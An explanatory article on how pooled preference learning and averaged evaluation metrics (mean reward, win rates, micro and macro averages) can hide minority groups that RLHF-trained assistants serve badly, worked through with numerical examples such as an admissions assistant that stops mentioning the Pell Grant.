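# How average reward scores can hide minority groups that preference learning fails

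## What does preference learning measure, and over whom does it average?

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's choices. Annotators, who may be paid contractors or ordinary users, compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developer then adjusts the system to produce more of what people pick. Most leading chatbots since ChatGPT have been trained with some version of this method. Developers usually pool everyone's choices into one dataset, train one model on it, and report one number for how well people like the result. That number can be high even when a small group of people gets answers that are bad for them.

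*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that builds an assistant to help high-school students with college admissions and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers come from well-off families, have no use for the grant and prefer answers that leave it out. Training on their choices makes the assistant mention the grant less often, which helps most students slightly but seriously harms those who rely on the assistant to learn how they could afford college.

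Suppose, as the paper does at one point, that 80% of the students are well-off and the rest are low-income. The utility of an answer is how good it is for a particular person. For illustration, let the answer without the grant have a utility of 0 for everyone. Let the answer with the grant have a utility of −1 for each well-off student, who has to read past it, and +10 for each low-income student. The average utility of the answer with the grant is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, so the assistant should mention the grant if the goal is to maximize average utility. But if each student votes for the answer that is better for them, 80% vote against mentioning it.

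The sum assumes that a point of utility means the same thing for a rich student and a poor one, which many economists would dispute. The conclusion here doesn't require that assumption to hold exactly, because the average stays positive as long as the grant information helps a low-income student more than four times as much as it bothers a well-off one.

### From a choice to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow a user's request. Second, the developer collects comparisons and fits a reward model to them, a second model that gives each response a single score. Finally, the developer trains the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that score well.

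Nobody observes utility directly, so getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If u(y) is a person's utility for response y, the probability that this person picks y over another response y′ is

P(y over y′) = σ(β × [u(y) − u(y′)]), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The link function here is the S-shaped logistic function σ, which turns a difference in utility into a probability of choosing. The inverse temperature β describes how reliably choices follow utility. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very large β the person always picks the better response. With β = 1, a well-off student for whom the grant answer is worse by 1 rejects it with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and picks it about one time in four. If everybody chose with this much noise, the grant would still lose the vote in the example, but with about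 58% against it instead of 80%.

The formula depends only on differences in utility. Adding 100 to all of a person's utilities changes none of the choice probabilities, so comparisons can show that somebody prefers one answer to another, but not that either is good. Lambert makes a related point about real data, that the chosen response is often just the better of the two offered and both may be wrong. β appears only as a multiplier of the utility difference, so a person who cares a little and chooses carefully can produce the same choice probabilities as one who cares a lot and chooses carelessly. The curve also flattens as differences grow, which makes it hard to distinguish a very strong preference from a moderately strong one.

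To fit a reward model, the developer replaces the utilities with scores r(y). For each recorded comparison, the model assigns probability σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) to the choice the annotator made. The developer adjusts the model to minimize the average negative log of that probability. With two answers and a very large number of votes, the best fit reproduces the vote shares. In the 80–20 version of the example, σ(r(grant) − r(other)) must equal 0.2, so the grant answer scores ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 points below the other one.

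The policy then trains against these scores, though not without restraint. A policy that chases the score alone can end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training:

average reward − λ × (distance from the reference policy).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Many papers write β for λ or for 1/λ. This β does not describe how reliably people choose.) The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(r/λ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

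Suppose the reference policy mentions the grant half the time. With λ = 1, the trained policy mentions it 20% of the time, the same share as in the vote. With λ = 0.25, it mentions the grant about 0.4% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an error that looks minor in the reward model can cause this kind of large change in behaviour once a policy optimizes hard against it.

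Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In place of the score, it uses λ times the difference between the policy's log-probability for a response and the reference policy's. DPO pools people just as RLHF does. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that both methods assume one reward function for the whole population.

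### Many people, one dataset

Drop that assumption and let the population consist of groups. Each group g has its own utility u_g and a mixture weight w_g, its share of the data, and the weights add up to 1. In the grant example they are 0.8 and 0.2. A comparison from the pool favours y over y′ with probability

P(y over y′) = Σ_g w_g × σ(β × [u_g(y) − u_g(y′)]).

This is essentially the set-up of Shirali and colleagues, who call the groups user types. The formula averages the groups' probabilities of choosing, which is not the same as averaging their utilities. The fitting procedure has access only to the left-hand side, because the developer merges the records without names and so loses the separate groups in the sum on the right.

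Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It can be demographic, such as income, but need not be. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged some comparisons by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. Merging the two parts makes the criterion behind each choice hidden context. So a "group" may be people who share a need or taste, or who use the system for a certain job, and one person can belong to several.

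None of this would matter much if people agreed. Halpern and colleagues grant that the usual approach, which treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise, has worked well on tasks where annotators mostly agree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, they had only one contractor label most comparisons, and with a single label no one can tell a mistake from a real difference in taste.

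OpenAI's researchers and customers influenced the preference data along with the contractors. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions, and the customers supplied the prompts, so the mix of tasks reflected what those customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues also anticipated the minority problem. They wrote that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, it may be right to give extra weight to labellers from that group.

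Two years earlier, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had argued in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that labellers should include members of the groups a model will affect. The 21 labellers who answered their voluntary survey were more likely to be White and American. Including affected groups is a sensible first step, but it would not save the grant, because the low-income students in the example are outvoted even though they already appear in the data in proportion to their share of customers.

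Outsiders know much less about current systems. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documentation of the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The early GPT and Claude papers describe their annotators' demographics, but later documents disclose almost nothing. Lambert adds that developers now mix human choices with preference labels from AI models, in undisclosed proportions. It is unclear whose preferences w_g would count in the AI labels.

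Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response helps only if training uses their answers. In the 2022 work behind the first Claude models, annotators marked the strength of each preference, but Anthropic's researchers discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest "as binary and of equal weight", in a passage Chalkidis quotes. Meta used more of this information for Llama 2, training for a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference was stronger. Even so, one annotator's "significantly better" may not mean the same as another's.

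### Two places where people get averaged

Many people's choices are first combined in training, which gives each response one score. These scores rank responses roughly by a voting rule called the Borda count, not by average utility.

The second is evaluation, in which the developer collects many judgments of a finished system and reports a mean reward, a win rate (the share of comparisons in which people prefer it to a rival) or an accuracy. A group can be overlooked at either stage. A company might pay close attention to low-income students in training but then choose between two candidate assistants by their pooled win rate, so that the one that leaves out the grant wins 80 to 20. Or it might train on pooled data but break down its evaluation results by income and catch the failure before release.

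Reward models are commonly judged by accuracy, the share of choices kept back from training in which the response people chose also gets the higher score. In the example, a reward model that marks down the grant answer is 80% accurate, because it is right about every well-off student and wrong about every low-income one. That figure would not seem worrying next to the 73% rate at which InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, warns that good accuracy is necessary for successful RLHF but not sufficient. Its reasons concern the details of the training run, and the make-up of the annotator pool is a further problem.

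A large study by the research-recruitment company Prolific shows some of what pooled evaluations leave out. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the US and UK, who talked to pairs of anonymous chatbots and picked a winner. Of the 28 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall with little doubt. But a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

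This is good evidence that one leaderboard does not fit everyone, but weaker evidence that anyone is badly served. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a drop of several places may reflect a small difference in how much people liked them. A model that ranks tenth among older users may still suit them well enough. Petrova and colleagues also reweighted their overall results to match census data. This corrects for recruiting too many people from one group and too few from another, but even in a perfectly representative average, a group that makes up 2% of the population counts for only 2%.

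### A group's utility is not the reward model's score

A badly served group may not show up as low reward, and the grant example shows why. We compare the policy trained with λ = 0.25 with the reference policy, counting the answer without the grant as zero for both utility and score.

| | Reference policy | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention the grant | 50% | 0.4% |
| Mean learned reward | −0.69 | −0.01 |
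| Average utility, all students | +0.60 | about 0 |
| Utility, well-off students | −0.50 | about 0 |
| Utility, low-income students | +5.00 | +0.04 |

Mean reward rises during training while average utility falls to almost nothing, and low-income students lose nearly all the benefit they were getting from the assistant. A developer watching only mean reward would conclude that all is well. Splitting the reward by income would not reveal the low-income students' dissatisfaction, because the reward model gives a response the same score whoever reads it. If both groups ask the same question of the same policy, their mean rewards are identical.

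When groups ask different questions, their mean rewards can differ, but the difference is hard to interpret because the fitting procedure only compares responses to the same prompt. Adding five points to the reward for every response to questions about financial aid would not change how well the rewards fit the data. A low mean reward on the questions that low-income students tend to ask could therefore come from an arbitrary offset in the scores for those prompts, and a high mean could hide the kind of loss shown in the table.

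## How can the average rise while a small group is failed?

In the table above, mean reward was a bad guide because it rose while average utility fell. Even if a developer could fix that by measuring every user's utility directly, average utility could still rise while a small group suffers badly.

Take a new policy that moves 95% of users from 0 to +1 and the other 5% from 0 to −10. The mean goes from 0 to

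0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.95 − 0.50 = +0.45.

The mean counts each group in proportion to its mixture weight, so a small gain for everyone else can offset a large loss in a small group. If a group with weight w loses L per person and everyone else gains G per person, the mean rises as long as L is less than G × (1 − w)/w. For a 5% group, the loss per person can be almost 19 times everyone else's gain, and for a 1% group, almost 99 times.

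The calculation is correct, and someone who cares only about total welfare could look at these figures and choose the new policy, knowing about the −10. But a developer who sees only the +0.45 can't distinguish this policy from one that makes everybody 0.45 better off.

### How low a group can fall

When a score has fixed limits, the mean does put a floor under each group, though often a useless one. Let the score run from 0 to 1. Write m for the overall mean, x for the group's mean and y for everyone else's, so that m = w × x + (1 − w) × y. Solving for x gives x = (m − (1 − w) × y)/w. This is lowest when everyone else is doing as well as possible, at y = 1, and x can't go below 0 in any case. So

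lowest possible x = the larger of 0 and (m − (1 − w))/w.

If the mean is 0.95 and the group makes up 5% of the population, the second term is (0.95 − 0.95)/0.05 = 0. The average can therefore be 0.95 even if the group is failed completely.

| Overall mean | Floor for a 1% group | Floor for a 5% group | Floor for a 20% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
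| 0.99 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

If the group's share is no larger than the gap between the mean and a perfect score, the mean can't rule out total failure for that group. This was the case for the 80% accurate reward model in the grant example.

Social scientists have used this reasoning for decades to study groups when they have only area-wide totals. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) give a general version in *Monotone Ecological Inference* and credit the method to Duncan and Davis (1953). They also show how to get a higher floor without labelling any individual, by applying the bound to parts of the data separately. Suppose the overall mean of 0.95 comes from two equally large sets of prompts. The 5% group wrote a tenth of the prompts in one set, where the mean is 0.98, and none in the other, where the mean is 0.92. The group's floor is now (0.98 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0.80 instead of 0.

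Slicing doesn't always help this much. In county data on Covid-19 vaccination, the basic bounds were too wide to rule out equal rates among Democrats and Republicans. Elzayn and colleagues could show that Democrats had the higher rate only by also assuming that differences between counties run in the same direction as differences between the parties within a county.

When scores have a maximum, the average limits how low a group of a given size can score, because everyone else's scores can only offset so much. Reward-model scores have no maximum, so a mean reward of +0.45 is consistent with 5% of people averaging −10 and everyone else +1, or with the same 5% averaging −1,000 and everyone else about +53. Mean reward alone therefore guarantees no minimum score for any group smaller than the whole population.

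Forcing the scores into a fixed range restores the guarantee but understates strong objections. If the scale in the opening example stopped at −1, the 5% of users at −10 would count as −1, and the mean would double from 0.45 to 0.90. Pairwise comparisons and win rates understate strong objections in a similar way.

An average can also hide errors about large groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that should reproduce how often people choose option A. In one half of the population, 80% choose it, and in the other half, 20% do. The model swaps the two rates, but its overall figure of 50% is still correct because the errors cancel.

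### When the better model has the lower average

So far the weights have stayed fixed, but if two models are tested on different mixtures of people, the average can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a company tests model A in a market where 90% of users are native English speakers and 10% are learners. A scores 0.80 with native speakers and 0.30 with learners. The company then expands abroad and tests model B on a mixture of 60% native speakers and 40% learners. B scores 0.85 with native speakers and 0.40 with learners.

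Model A: 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75

Model B: 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.67

B is better for both groups but has a lower average score. A fair comparison holds the mixture of users fixed. On A's original mixture, B would score 0.805 against A's 0.75, and on B's mixture, A would score 0.60 against B's 0.67. Better answers raised the average by 0.055, while the larger share of learners lowered it by 0.135. Assigning users to the two models at random would also prevent the problem, because both models would then serve roughly the same mixture of users.

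Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) defines it as a relationship between two variables that reverses when the population is divided into subpopulations. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for a pooled result that hides harm but doesn't reverse. The paper examines whether targeting a language model's bias on one attribute during alignment makes it more biased on others. The pooled results showed no such effect, but splitting them by context revealed significant deterioration in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

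### Where the weights come from

A group's weight in a preference dataset results from many decisions about collecting and cleaning the data, most of which have little to do with how much anyone thinks the group should count. The weight may therefore differ from the group's share of the population.

The first cause is recruitment, which can leave some groups underrepresented. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) cites research finding that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, were on average 20 years younger than respondents to a national US election survey and more likely to be Democrats.

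People in the pool also contribute very unequal amounts of data. Anthropic hired US-based Mechanical Turk workers for the dataset in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and at one stage roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. This was an easy way to check quality, but it may also have favoured people who write fluently.

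A group recruited in proportion to its size can still be underrepresented in the data if its members complete fewer comparisons. If 5 of 100 annotators belong to a group and complete 20 comparisons each, while the other 95 complete 100 each, the group makes up 5% of the people but about 1% of the data. This matters only if annotators who complete more comparisons choose differently from the rest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculated one of its measures twice, first weighting all comparisons equally and then all annotators equally. The results differed by less than one point in each category.

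Changing the whole annotator pool affects single comparisons more than rankings. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each pair of responses. When the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet the ranking of the six models in the dataset was the same whichever group supplied the labels. That stability was partly luck, since Jha estimates that a similar switch would reorder a ten-model ranking with probability 0.86. Reward models train on individual comparisons, so these disagreements can affect them even when the ranking is stable.

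The choice of prompts also affects how much weight each group gets. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled the languages in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA's public dataset, in proportion to their presence in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered before April 2023. Indonesian makes up 2.1% of the multilingual part, or about 170 of the 40,476 samples in the full dataset (0.4%). Indonesia has more than 270 million people, but the 0.4% share reflects who was sharing ChatGPT conversations in early 2023.

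Something similar happens on Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted separate rankings to votes in different language families. Grok-4 was among the top five models overall but came last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. That ranking may be partly noise, because some families lack direct comparisons between many of the models. Arena's public data also don't identify voters, so outsiders can't tell how many votes came from the same person.

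Even a well-represented group can't express a preference for something that never appears among the options. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) drew sets of four responses to everyday prompts from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional rather than secular values. Asking a model to write four responses representing diverse values raised the average to 60%. With most of the original sets, a user who wanted a religious answer to a question about grief would have had to choose among secular ones, and the data would have recorded that choice.

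### What happens to disagreement

After collecting the choices, developers have to decide what to do with ties and conflicts. *Diverging Preferences* describes majority voting as standard when several annotators judge the same pair, and it reduces a minority's weight further. Suppose 20% of annotators always prefer one response and 80% always prefer the other. If three randomly chosen annotators judge each pair, the minority's choice wins only when at least two of the three belong to it. The probability is

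3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

When the majority vote of three annotators decides each label, a group with 20% of the votes gets about 10% of the labels. With five annotators per pair, it gets about 6%. A group with 5% of the votes gets 0.7% of the labels with three annotators per pair. Adding annotators therefore makes the labels reflect the majority's views more reliably and everyone else's less.

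In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five annotators rate each pair of responses on a scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, and the researchers keep the three ratings that agree most. If three people call the second response better and two call the first much better, the researchers discard the two dissenting ratings. If two people call the second response better and two call the first much better, any three ratings are too far apart, so the researchers drop the pair, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important. If annotators split evenly between slight preferences, the researchers keep the pair in the dataset as a tie but don't use it to train the reward model.

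There are good reasons for this kind of cleaning. Many of the samples involve code or science, where a dissenting rating may be wrong, and reward models trained on the data had the top scores on two benchmarks when the paper came out. But the filter also applies to matters of taste. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement among annotators and credit it partly to the filtering. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, warns against treating agreement produced this way as evidence of quality.

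Training on every annotator's labels is not enough to solve the problem. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models trained this way still score the two responses about as far apart when annotators disagree as when they agree.

The rule for ties can greatly change how often two groups appear to disagree. When Jha counted every split between two annotators as a tie, experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 2.5% of all pairs. When splits instead went to whichever response appeared first, the figure was 29.8%. Arena visitors can also mark both answers as bad. Moondra and colleagues left those votes out of their analysis, although people whom every model serves badly would probably vote that way.

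### Micro and macro averages

A developer who knows which group each comparison came from can choose how much each group counts in the evaluation. A micro average counts every comparison equally, so large groups dominate it. A macro average takes the mean for each group, then averages those means with equal weight. Below are scores between 0 and 1 for three versions of an assistant across three groups of users.

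| | Comparisons | Current version | Update P | Update Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 900 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Medium group | 80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Small group | 20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Micro average | | 0.870 | 0.886 | 0.888 |
| Macro average | | 0.600 | 0.573 | 0.650 |

Update P halves the small group's score. The micro average still rises, but the macro average falls, as it should. Update Q also halves the small group's score, but the medium group gains so much that both averages rise. A macro average can therefore hide a failure too.

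The macro average also depends on how the analyst draws the groups. If the analyst split the large group into ten age bands, each scoring 0.90, the current version's macro average would rise from 0.60 to about 0.83 with no change to the assistant. The macro average is also noisy, because one comparison from the small group moves it as much as 45 from the large group.

The micro and macro averages differ only when a group's score is related to its size. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with DPO using two public preference datasets, and measured how much more probability it gave to the responses people had chosen than to those they had rejected. Education groups that contributed few comparisons tended to score below both averages. The test sets had only 425 comparisons each, so the figures for the smallest groups must come from very few people.

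### When badly served users leave

Researchers worked out much of this for classifiers before chatbots became common. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) recounts a well-known 2021 study of software that detects disease in chest X-rays. The software scored above 0.90 overall on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the study found that it missed disease most often in patients who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group.

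Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, gave the name "representation disparity" to a low average error combined with a high error for a small group. They also added a dynamic that the examples above leave out. Users who get bad results tend to leave, and a group that loses members has a smaller weight the next time the developer trains the model. In their model,

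users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers,

where the share who stay falls as the group's error rises.

Average satisfaction can rise just because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups join a service every month. Each month the service satisfies 90% of one group and 50% of the other, and the dissatisfied users leave. In the first month the groups are equal in size and 70% of users are satisfied. The groups stop growing when departures match arrivals, at 1,000 users for the first and 200 for the second. By then 83% of users are satisfied, although the service hasn't improved for anyone. The average rose because the badly served group's share of users fell from half to a sixth.

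Retraining makes things worse because the developer fits the model to the users who remain. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classifier that began with 1,000 users from each of two groups and served both about equally well. One group became slightly smaller by chance, and each round of training then favoured the larger group a little more. In most runs, the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, and by round 500 the group had almost disappeared from the data.

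The researchers also tested the idea with 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers, who used an autocomplete system to retype tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English. The workers rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system, and the researchers used these answers to simulate who would stay. For African-American English, median satisfaction under ordinary training was 3.7 out of 5 and retention was 70%. Under a method that concentrates on high-error cases, the figures were 4.0 and 85%. This is evidence that training affects people's willingness to stay, but nobody in the study actually left, and the workers were copying assigned tweets.

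Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) later proved, in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, that under certain conditions a group whose share starts to fall will keep shrinking. Common fairness rules don't stop this loop unless they equalize whatever makes people leave. For example, equal approval rates may do little for a group that leaves because of errors.

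*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows that a system can end up failing a group that had no initial disadvantage. Its simulated recommender system starts with 496 users from one group and 504 from the other. Newcomers tend to resemble existing users, and the system becomes skewed. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) also describes disadvantaged groups that receive steadily worse recommendations as the system retrains on behaviour it has shaped.

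None of these studies measured the loop in a deployed chatbot, and it probably works differently there. Hired annotators don't quit because the finished product serves them badly, so their weights needn't change when users leave. The loop is more plausible where developers take prompts or ratings from their own users, as OpenAI did with its customers' prompts for InstructGPT. The loop also depends on dissatisfied people having somewhere else to go. A low-income student with no other source of college advice may keep using the assistant that never mentions the grant, and a developer who tracks retention would count that student as satisfied.

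## Why does a strong objection count for so little in pairwise comparisons?

In a pairwise comparison, the only way to object to a response is to pick the other one. A person who finds it slightly worse and a person who finds it appalling both do that, and the dataset records the same choice. A difference can emerge over many comparisons, because people choose with some noise and someone with a mild preference will now and then pick the response they like less. The logistic curve determines how large that difference is. With β = 1, it gives these rates:

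| How much worse the response is for a person | How often that person rejects it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

A person who clearly dislikes a response (worse by 3) and one who hates it (worse by 10) vote almost the same way. Their votes differ only in how often they pick the response by mistake, which is about once in 21 comparisons for the first person and once in 22,000 for the second, far more comparisons than any annotator makes.

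The curve flattens because noise in people's judgments affects their choices less as the utility gap grows. Halpern and colleagues define a link function generally as any increasing function F of the utility gap for which F(t) = 1 − F(−t), and its shape reflects this noise. On each comparison, a person's impression of a response is its utility plus a random error, and the person picks the response with the better impression. Errors often reverse a small gap but almost never a large one. Once the gap is much bigger than the errors, widening it further barely changes how often the person picks the response with higher utility.

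Pairwise comparisons reveal how strongly people prefer a response only through the noise in their choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that if people always picked the better response, a strong preference would look the same as a choice between two almost equally good ones. With Bradley–Terry noise and many repeated choices by one person, a developer could work out that person's utilities, apart from an arbitrary constant. But preference datasets contain only a few choices from each of many people, and once the developer pools them anonymously, they cannot in general recover the intensities.

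### Averaging probabilities instead of utilities

Suppose a response is better by 6 for half the population and worse by 2 for the other half, so the average gain is 2. One person with a gain of 2 would pick it 88% of the time. The mixed population picks it only 56% of the time, which corresponds to a learned gain of 0.23. The learned gain is lower than the average gain because the fit matches the choice probability averaged over people, which differs from the choice probability of someone with the average gain.

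Shirali and colleagues approximate the discrepancy as follows:

average of σ(gap) ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap.

The term σ″, the curvature of the logistic function, has the opposite sign to the average gap, so disagreement pulls the pooled probability towards 50%. This makes a preference look weaker than it is, but reversing it requires a lopsided population, in which a few people lose a lot and many gain a little.

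Pooling different users' choices also means that a single set of scores generally can't reproduce them, because, as Shirali and colleagues prove, a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is generally not a Bradley–Terry model. Suppose there are three answers to the same question. Answer A is basic. Answer B adds something worth 5 to half the users and nothing to the rest. Answer C keeps that addition and includes another worth 5 to the other half and nothing to the first. Then B beats A 74.7% of the time, and C beats B 74.7% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model the log-odds of these two comparisons add up, so the model predicts that C beats A 89.7% of the time. But C is worth 5 more than A to every user, so it actually wins 99.3% of the time.

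Collecting more data doesn't help. The fitted scores will be a compromise among the three results, and the compromise will depend on which pairs the annotators happened to see.

### Seventy people who gain and thirty who lose

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give a small example in which the learned reward has the wrong sign. There are two answers, and everyone values the first at 0. The second is worth +1 to a share α of the population and −M to the rest. The average utility of the second answer is

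α × 1 − (1 − α) × M,

which is negative whenever α is below M/(M + 1). As in the grant example, the learned reward matches the vote share, so

σ(learned reward) = α × σ(1) + (1 − α) × σ(−M).

Let 70% of people gain 1 and 30% lose M:

| M | Average utility | Share choosing the second answer | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | 59.2% | +0.37 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | +0.10 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | +0.05 |
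| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | +0.05 |

As M rises from 1 to 3, the average utility turns negative, but the learned reward stays positive. As M rises from 10 to 100, the average utility falls by 27 points, while the learned reward falls by less than 0.0001.

The formula also shows that a small enough group can never win. However large M becomes, σ(−M) can't fall below zero, so the share choosing the second answer can't fall below α × σ(1), or 0.731α. The learned reward turns negative only when that share drops below one half, which requires

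α < 1/(2 × 0.731) = 0.684.

If less than about 32% of the population loses, no loss is large enough to make the learned reward negative.

At M = 10, the second answer is bad on average as soon as the losers exceed one person in eleven, or 9.1%. Any group between 9.1% and 31.6% therefore loses enough to make the answer a bad one, but has too few votes to show it. At M = 3 the range is narrower, from 25% to 33.8%. (Aouad and colleagues state the failure for majorities between 0.7 and 1 − 1/M, a range that is empty at M = 3. The exact upper limit is M/(M + 1), which is 0.75 there and covers the example.)

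The 32% figure depends on the majority gaining exactly 1. A minority that size can win only because people who gain 1 still pick the other answer 27% of the time. If they gained 3, they would choose more reliably, and the minority would have to be 47.5% of the population. If they gained 0.1, they would choose almost at random, and 4.8% would be enough. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people prefer a response by 0.5, while the other 10% find it offensive and 10.5 worse than the alternative. Its average utility is 0.6 lower than the alternative's, yet people choose it 56% of the time. With a majority gain of 0.5, the offended group would have to make up almost 20% of the population to change the result.

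A minority's objection therefore prevails when the majority hardly cares, but it mostly fails when the majority has a clear opposing preference, even one much weaker than the minority's.

### How much each person counts

Reward models score millions of different responses, so Aouad and colleagues also work out a more general case. Each person has a list of tastes θ, one number for each feature of a response, and the person's utility is the sum of the features weighted by those tastes. If the differences between the compared responses follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the fitted reward is proportional to

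the average over people of weight(θ) × θ,

where weight(θ) is the average of p × (1 − p) over the compared pairs, and p is the probability that this person picks the first response. Maximizing average utility would give everybody the same weight.

The quantity p × (1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no choice. It is 0.25 for someone who picks each response half the time, 0.20 for someone who picks one response 73% of the time, and 0.05 at 95%. People with firm opinions therefore get the least weight, because their choices are the easiest to predict.

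A counterexample in the paper's appendix shows the effect. To put it in concrete terms, suppose responses differ in detail and humour. Half the annotators value a unit of detail at +2 and a unit of humour at −1. The other half don't care about detail and value humour at +1. On average, detail is worth +1 and humour is worth 0. But the first half have stronger preferences overall and choose more predictably, so their weight is 0.14, compared with 0.21 for the other half. In the fitted reward, humour is therefore worth almost a quarter as much as detail.

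For normally distributed data, the fitted reward still reflects the direction of a strong preference but loses most of its strength. Aouad and colleagues conclude that, in the limit, the fit ignores the people who care most, but that goes too far in this case. Even someone with very strong tastes finds some pairs nearly tied, so their weight falls only in inverse proportion to the strength of their tastes. Their total influence, weight times strength, therefore levels off instead of vanishing. If the typical gap between two responses is 1 for one person and 10 for another, the second person has ten times as much influence on an average of utilities, but only about 1.9 times as much on the fitted reward. Making the second person's tastes any stronger would add less than 2% to that 1.9.

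The result can also be pictured as a lottery, without assuming normally distributed data. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that pooled RLHF gives each person the same expected utility as they would get from drawing one annotator at random for each query and following that annotator's choice. A strong opinion doesn't raise an annotator's chance of being drawn. The proof assumes that utilities are weighted sums of fixed features and that the model faces the same mix of queries in use as in training.

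In the lottery, a model picks between two responses with the probabilities implied by their scores, so a minority's preferred response still gets its share of the draws. A policy that optimizes harder against the same scores, like the one that almost never mentioned the grant, is far worse for the minority.

### The same loss in a win rate

Win rates come from the same kind of choices, so evaluation has the same weakness. Suppose a company compares a new assistant with its old one, and the new one is better by 1 for 95% of users and worse by 2 for the other 5%. An update then makes it worse by 10 for the 5% and changes nothing for anyone else.

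| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Mean utility gain | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Win rate against the old assistant | 70.0% | 69.5% |

The mean falls by almost half, while the win rate falls by about half a percentage point. The company would need roughly 45,000 comparisons of each version to distinguish a drop that small from sampling noise. If the update also improved the assistant by just 0.04 for the other 95%, the win rate would rise.

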